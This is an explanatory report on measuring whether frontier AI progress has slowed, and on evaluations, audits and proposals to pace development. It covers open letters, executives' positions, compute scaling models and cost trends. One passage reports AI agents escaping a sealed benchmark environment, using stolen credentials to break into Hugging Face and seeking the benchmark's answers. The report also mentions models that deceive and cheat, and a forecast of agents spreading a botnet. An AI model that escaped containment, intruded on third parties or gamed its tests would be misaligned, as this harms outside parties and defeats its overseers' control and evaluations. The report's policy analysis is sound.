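# Measuring whether frontier AI progress has slowed, and how audits and evaluations could become regulation

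## Why the speed of AI progress became a policy question

The pace of AI progress is how fast the best AI models become more capable. People have argued about it for years, and an open letter called for a pause as early as 2023. In 2026, employees of AI companies, and then their chief executives, warned publicly that capability might grow faster than their ability to control it, and they asked governments to help. They called the remedy pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances. There is no agreed way to measure that speed, and the companies that would have to slow down hold most of the evidence about it.

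### How developers build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The two developers at the centre of the 2026 debate are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

Developers first pretrain a model by feeding a neural network an enormous body of text and other data, cut into short pieces called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but mostly just continues text. Post-training makes it useful. Developers train it on examples of good work and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned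 a high score. Running the finished model is called inference. Capability also depends on this stage, because a model that uses more computation to reason through a problem usually answers better.

Developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would finish in two weeks at full speed, but in practice they would take perhaps a month because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

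Developers test what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. ExploitGym, for instance, tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Benchmarks make models comparable, but once the best models solve nearly every task, the scores no longer separate them. Flat scores may therefore mean that progress has stopped or only that the benchmark is too easy to show it. A model that has already seen the answers also scores higher than it otherwise would. Gains can come from pretraining, post-training or longer reasoning, so a measure that tracks one of these can miss progress in the others.

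### The July statement

The timeline in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) begins on April 7, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test.

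In that incident, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, were attempting the ExploitGym benchmark in a sealed environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the benchmark's answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

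A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control, and that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was for Washington to back international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, or for anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify a rate, measure or event that would trigger a slowdown.

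Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the number of signatories to this narrowness, because someone who doubts that it is time to use the tools can still want them ready. The signatories' personal comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, support this explanation. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, fears every path he sees that does not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. OpenAI's Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement conflicted and said he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Micah Carroll,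 also at OpenAI, raised the possibility of an indefinite ban. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what the ability to pace the frontier would mean.

The list is weaker evidence of agreement across the industry than its length suggests. Of the 1,134 signatories in that first-day copy, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, compared with 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by August 2. Management was involved as well as staff. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

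### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the stronger demand on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He expected advances to feel quick even at the slower pace. He wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm it, and he was explicit that it does not mean halting training.

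Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This is a factual claim from someone with data that outsiders lack. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is well documented, but the forecast is much less secure. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) carried the objection that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at it, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test.

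In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

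His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) lists the terms: badges, company laptops, and a right to publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company may black out passages that are sensitive for security, legal or business reasons.
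- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some such agreements, so governments would have to help.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei's plan would slow American companies only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allows, and he wants export controls on advanced chips to protect that lead.

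### Support and opposition

Altman agreed the same day and promised to give evaluators the same access. A day later, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that the pace should slow, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, posted "Dario is right." Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, wrote in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that endorsements that name no rate commit the endorser to nothing. That is fair, but the promise to admit evaluators is more concrete, and outsiders can see whether a company keeps it.

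Other executives disagreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Sinha adds that in August the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceXAI had called President Donald Trump and stopped a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. His example, reported in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, was Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent. The Hugging Face incident counts against that argument because the agents attacked a third party, and a developer's customers have little reason to punish harm that falls on someone else.

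Trump rejected the idea within two days. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland on September 13, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also called the risks a hoax, even though his administration had spent the summer restricting individual frontier models. The reaction from Beijing was also negative. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described the idea as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said instead that regulation would not be enough and called for an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium.

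### The commercial motive

Many critics suspected that the companies wanted a slower race because they would profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had done so by the start of December, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thought the companies were motivated instead by the enormous liability they would face if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He told them to go ahead and slow down, since they didn't need anyone's permission.

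The economic version of the charge is that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs. A company that is alone in admitting outside evaluators is at a disadvantage, but if the state then requires every company to admit them, the one that has already adapted has the advantage. The columnist in Il Foglio cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to the bootleggers who profit from a ban on selling alcohol and the Baptists who support it on principle. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy rules would strangle young companies that lack the money to comply.

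This worry has some merit, but who gains depends on the details of the rule. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's own proposal from June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but the worry still applies to challengers rich enough to threaten Anthropic, because the rule would cover them. A cap on only the most advanced models could even hurt the leading developer, because its competitors could keep catching up. Sinha adds that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, which seems inconsistent with the idea that the company has captured its regulator.

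The objection is strongest on the choice of evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But Sinha points out that the state employs bank examiners, whereas Anthropic would invite its evaluators, sign their contracts and keep a power to redact. The American Conservative also alleges personal and funding ties between METR and Anthropic's leadership, though METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator for $1 billion over five years. All this would give a company's rivals, or a foreign government, grounds to doubt an evaluator's findings, though it doesn't show that the findings would be wrong.

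### Why a slowdown needs a measure and a checker

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Two different games fit that description, and they call for different policies. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, played once, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so only a penalty will change its choice, even if it has proof that the rivals have slowed. Sinha calls the other game Trust, and takes it from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In this game, both sides would rather pause, and each races only because it fears the other will. Reliable information about what the rival is doing may be enough to let both pause. Both remedies depend on measurement, since regulators need it to detect breaches and companies need it to confirm that their rivals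 have paused.

Violations of a limit on AI development would be hard to detect. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War agreement that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one serving customers. Sinha recalls that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere but not one below ground.

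Anthropic's latest step is a small example of the problem. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Only Anthropic knows the original schedule. Even if outsiders could confirm the delay, post-training might have kept improving capability in the meantime.

A claim that progress has stalled is just as hard to check. The more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so anyone judging the frontier by the products on sale would have missed it. When he signed the July statement, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI said that rules that apply only to public models may push the most advanced work into private systems and "slow access without slowing the frontier". Dawn Song of Meta wrote that any pacing mechanism must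 be international and measurable, with evaluations that others can verify.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria, using evidence the public cannot see. Pacing needs both. If only the company can make a measurement, everyone else has to take its word for the result, and without an agreed measure, an auditor has nothing definite to check. OpenAI has since proposed a shared measure of pace, and METR has reported findings from inside Anthropic.

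Two questions follow. How could anyone know that frontier progress has slowed, rather than become more expensive, moved out of public view or exceeded what the tests can measure? How could the outside evaluations, audits and standards that would answer that question become binding rules for AI companies?

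## What it means for progress to slow

People who say that AI progress has slowed may mean any of five things:

- The best models gain less capability per year than they used to. If the fall lasts, it is a slowdown in the strict sense, whatever its cause.
- Each further step costs more. Developers keep up the old pace, but only by spending more on every new model.
- The inputs grow more slowly. Developers add computing power, data or researchers at a lower rate than before, and capability may or may not suffer.
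- The public gets fewer new models, or gets them later, because developers keep their best work in-house for longer.
- Adoption slows. Fewer new people and businesses take up AI, whatever the models can do.

Amodei and the July signatories were worried about capability, which can keep growing under a policy that affects only releases or adoption. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, makes this distinction in a December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect China. It counts limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, as pacing, but not longer safety testing before release, because a company's models keep improving during the testing.

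Adoption can rise while capability stays flat. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) pointed out that the flaws of early language models did little damage partly because almost nobody depended on them. If businesses keep adopting AI during a plateau, the next strong model will spread much faster, leaving less time to find its flaws.

### Public models and internal models

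The best model that exists (the internal frontier) can be months ahead of the best model that outsiders can use (the public frontier). On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published charts of its models' progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

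A change in the gap between finishing a model and releasing it can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a company has always released its models three months after finishing them and now decides to wait nine. Customers get nothing new for an extra six months, though progress inside the company hasn't slowed, and then improvements arrive at the old rate.

Public releases can also hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. But METR, which saw Anthropic's internal models too, estimated that capability was rising about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

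### Deliberate and forced slowing

Companies may slow down by choice or because they have to. Leicht suggests that investors may cut funding if profits don't come, or that the prevailing technique may turn out to be unsuitable for important tasks, so that researchers lose time switching to another. Shortages of chips or data can also force a slowdown. The cause matters because it affects how the slowdown ends. A chip shortage lasts until someone builds more data centres, whereas a company can drop a voluntary limit at any time. Leicht also warns that computing power keeps getting cheaper during a plateau, so progress afterwards can be abrupt.

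A deliberate delay can leave the pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected this to make up for some of the lost time. Even if it made up for none, the effect would be hard to see from outside. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Six weeks at that rate is 1.6 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score an uncertainty range almost 7 points wide. A single six-week delay also makes each later model only six weeks late. The pace falls only if later models fall further behind schedule or each one brings a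 smaller gain.

### A simple model of pace

Developers improve their models by using more computing power and by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the number of operations by the efficiency of the methods that use them. A company that learns to train an equally good model with half the operations has doubled its effective compute on the same hardware.

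Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled capability as rising in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Under this rule, ten times the compute always buys the same gain, whether a developer goes from 10^24 to 10^25 operations or from 10^25 to 10^26. Write C for physical compute, A for efficiency and s for the number of index points that a tenfold increase buys:

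capability = s × log10(C × A) + a constant

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the yearly pace has two parts:

pace = s × (log10 of the yearly growth factor of C + log10 of the yearly growth factor of A)

As an illustration, suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 6-fold, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, or 1.38 powers of ten. If the index rises by 14 points a year, s is 14 ÷ 1.38, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in effective compute. The table shows how the pace would change if the growth rates changed and s stayed the same.

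| Scenario | Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4× | 6× | 24× | 14 |
| Compute grows more slowly | 2× | 6× | 12× | 11 |
| Compute stops growing | none | 6× | 6× | 8 |
| Efficiency grows more slowly | 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 |
| Extra compute makes up for slower efficiency growth | 8× | 3× | 24× | 14 |

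On this model, if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at more than half its previous pace. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore slow progress but not stop it.

In the last row, the compute needed for each step rises, but the index still gains 14 points a year, so there is no slowdown. After three years, the developer needs 512 times its original compute instead of 64 times. Someone tracking only the index would not notice this until the developer ran out of money or chips. Meanwhile, the price of a fixed capability would keep falling, because better methods would cut the compute needed to match any given model by two-thirds each year.

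The 6-fold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues took three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and measured how much capability the extra compute added. They attributed the rest of the frontier's rise to better methods. Across the three families, the estimates ranged from no improvement in efficiency to a 50-fold improvement a year. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their own scale. Their central estimate is that it would still have risen by 0.3 units a year if compute had stayed fixed, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The 8 points in the table could therefore be as few as 3 or as many as 13.

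Other methods widen the disagreement. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a figure ten times higher than the central estimate. A critic replied that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, so later models look unusually efficient by comparison.

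### Efficiency research needs compute too

Efficiency depends partly on compute, although the model treats the two as independent. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many better methods deliver their full benefit only in large training runs. Improvements that work equally well at every size accounted for only about a tenth of the total gain at 2023 levels of compute.

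In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this dependence in their model of the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. They assume that only computing power for experiments limits efficiency research. Under this assumption, after an adjustment lasting some months, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the pace of progress.

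This would change the table a good deal. Slowing compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold a year halves the number of doublings, so efficiency growth would drop from 6-fold to about 2.4-fold. The pace would fall to 7 points, rather than the 11 in the simple model. If compute stopped growing, progress would fade towards zero. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The time horizon then reaches one month in 2033, four years later than the earlier trend implied.

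Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their key assumption is contestable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on the same chips. They tested their model on two families of models and found that the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but this test does not show what limits efficiency research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite view. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he thinks progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Past trends cannot easily settle the disagreement because compute and efficiency have risen together. It matters for policy because a limit on compute might nearly stop progress or barely slow it.

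### Post-training changed the exchange rate

The model also assumes that extra compute is equally useful wherever a developer uses it. That stopped being true around September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

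Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would have cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would have cost only another $4 million. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In the simple model, this looks like a sudden, large increase in efficiency.

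Tripling post-training compute takes relatively little additional compute only while post-training uses much less than pretraining. Once the two use the same amount, tripling post-training takes as much additional compute as tripling pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch thought post-training could keep growing at its then-current rate for little more than a year.

### The "scaling wall" of 2024 and 2025

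In late 2024, reports spread that making models larger was no longer improving them much. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI that December, describes the main reports. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was late.

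Two OpenAI releases in 2025 seemed to confirm the reports. The company released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February, and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes Altman's warning that it "won't crush benchmarks". GPT-5 followed in August and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the consensus among testers he trusted was that the model was "an incremental improvement". According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, some people pushed back their forecasts for advanced AI after the launch, and a few talked about the end of pretraining.

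The disappointment with Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, is roughly what the logarithmic rule predicts. OpenAI had scaled up pretraining about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but only about tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so even if scaling worked as before, the gain from the extra compute should have been about half as large as the previous one. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute should add about 0.4 units, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4. The estimate is too uncertain to prove that scaling still worked as before, but it gives no sign that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly because OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that scored higher.

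OpenAI also had practical reasons not to train a much larger model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would have taken about 10^27 operations and occupied around half of those chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. Post-training a smaller model was cheaper and quicker, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Although the final training run shrank, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

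Claude 3.5 Opus existed, but the public never saw it. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Understanding AI objected that customers would have paid a high price for a dramatically better model, and pointed to OpenAI's new $200-a-month subscription. That is a good reason to doubt that Opus was dramatically better, but a poor reason to think that progress had slowed, because the benefit could turn up in Sonnet.

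Meanwhile, capability was rising faster than before. Epoch's analysis of its index finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, months before the first reports that progress had hit a wall. Ho and colleagues found a similar change in their data, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their result is not enough on its own, because their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

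GPT-5 felt like a small step largely because people compared it with o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. GPT-5 scored 0.14 units higher than o3, compared with the gain of about 0.17 expected from the average trend, and more than a full unit higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The claim that AI had hit a wall was wrong, but pretraining did more or less stall in OpenAI's main models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which is their average error in predicting the next token of unseen data. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that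 nearly all of OpenAI's other progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a supporting comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in which GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

The pretraining lull ended as well. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. In October 2025, Transformer had called the lull a pause rather than a halt. It expected a return to much larger training runs, but none of 10^27 operations before 2027. Anthropic's progress did not depend on runs of that size. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the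 frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations.

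## What the record of costs shows

Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, although most of its 2026 training runs were fairly small. Meanwhile, the price of having AI do any particular task has fallen sharply. People cite the falling price as evidence that progress is fast, and the rising spending as evidence that it is getting harder. The two trends are compatible because the falling price is for a fixed level of performance, while the rising spending is for building and running the best model of the day, which keeps changing.

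### The price of a fixed capability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Epoch compared the cheapest ways to reach the same score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

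One of the five is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less.

Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology erode that premium.

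Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a slower decline, with the cost of a given benchmark score falling 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each cost by multiplying the tokens a model used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. They found that prices fell faster for higher scores, by 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom one. Their overall estimate is reasonably close to the previous one, given the different periods and benchmarks.

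Prices can fall without technical progress. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been running at large losses, so investors may be subsidizing part of the price drop. But a constant subsidy lowers prices only once, so the subsidy would have to grow every year to explain years of falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues provide a better check by looking separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, the researchers still found that prices fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better methods.

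A more serious doubt is whether benchmark scores reflect useful work. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Epoch's own warning that developers can tune models to a test without improving them as much on real tasks. If developers do this most with their small, cheap models, the price of real work has fallen by less than 13-fold a year.

### Spending at the frontier

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Companies that build data centres have to invest well in advance. In 2025, Transformer reported that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres and that Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion.

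Spending is only a rough guide to how much computing power a company gets. The cost of renting chips had been falling by around 30% a year, but Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. While rents rise, part of any increase in spending buys no extra computation. Chip counts, on the other hand, can understate growth in computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

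Even computing power understates what the hardware can do. Epoch AI found that capacity measured in basic arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

The cost of running the best models has risen too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it has increased 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high reasoning setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

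Customers noticed this in 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that, until Anthropic's Fable, new models cost the same as the old ones or less, so economising hardly seemed worth the trouble. Billing data from 70,000 companies show that in July they spent three and a half times as much on the older Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Willison takes this as a sign that Fable's cost was limiting its use.

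Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the best model of one year costs $10 a task. A year later, at Epoch's average rate, the same performance costs about 77 cents, a saving of more than 90%. But if the new best model costs five times as much to run as the old one did, a customer who always buys the best pays $50 a task.

The falling price may encourage developers to spend more. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that a lead over competitors is hard to turn into large profits when it may not last. A developer that wants to charge a premium must therefore keep producing better models. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic undercut its own month-old Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5, which performs about as well on many tasks, according to Xataka. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than the previous Opus.

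### How much progress did longer reasoning buy?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much of the recent progress depends on spending more each time someone uses a model. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises the reasoning. A developer pays for training once and spreads that cost over all its users, but it pays for inference on every request. If harder problems require longer reasoning, each advance raises the cost of every use, and having more customers doesn't reduce it. Ord concludes that this cost will persist. If so, rising benchmark scores overstate how much AI can do at a price people will pay.

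Epoch's reply accepts Ord's logic but rejects the assumption that reaching a given level of performance will stay expensive. If that cost falls 13-fold a year, a task that costs ten times too much becomes affordable in about eleven months. This is a good answer to the claim that any particular task will stay too expensive, but it doesn't address the claim that developers achieved part of the progress by spending more, since the best models can keep getting more expensive while less capable ones get cheaper.

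Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much benchmark progress came from higher spending. They estimated how fast scores rose over time, first without adjusting for cost and then holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast at constant cost, so roughly half of the measured progress went along with higher spending on inference. Holding cost constant made much less difference on a mathematics competition test and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly making it more expensive to run, had done more for those skills.

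The estimate of half is imprecise because newer models tend to be both better and more expensive, and a regression on past data can't fully separate the two. But Epoch AI's index is consistent with it. Models without long reasoning have gained only 6 points a year on the index, against 14 for the frontier as a whole. Longer answers can't account for the whole difference, because reasoning models also receive extra training, which developers pay for once.

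Ord has also asked whether the cost of running AI agents is rising exponentially along with the length of the tasks they can complete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this by limiting how much a model's work could cost relative to a human's and discarding results that exceeded the limit. Under the strictest limit, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. This is fairly strong evidence that overspending does not explain the trend. But Redwood acknowledges that models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any length, which would make them look more affordable than they are across a normal workload.

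Developers can also get a one-off jump by spending much more on training compute. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos appeared to deliver about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Todd noted that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. If the jump came from an unusually big increase in training compute, it brought later progress forward, and Anthropic couldn't repeat it with every release. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a different explanation from Anthropic, which said that the gains it could identify came from human research and that it would not publish the details. Both explanations may be true, since a developer can apply a better method to a bigger model. Outsiders cannot tell from a price and a score how much each contributed.

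### What Anthropic disclosed about training compute

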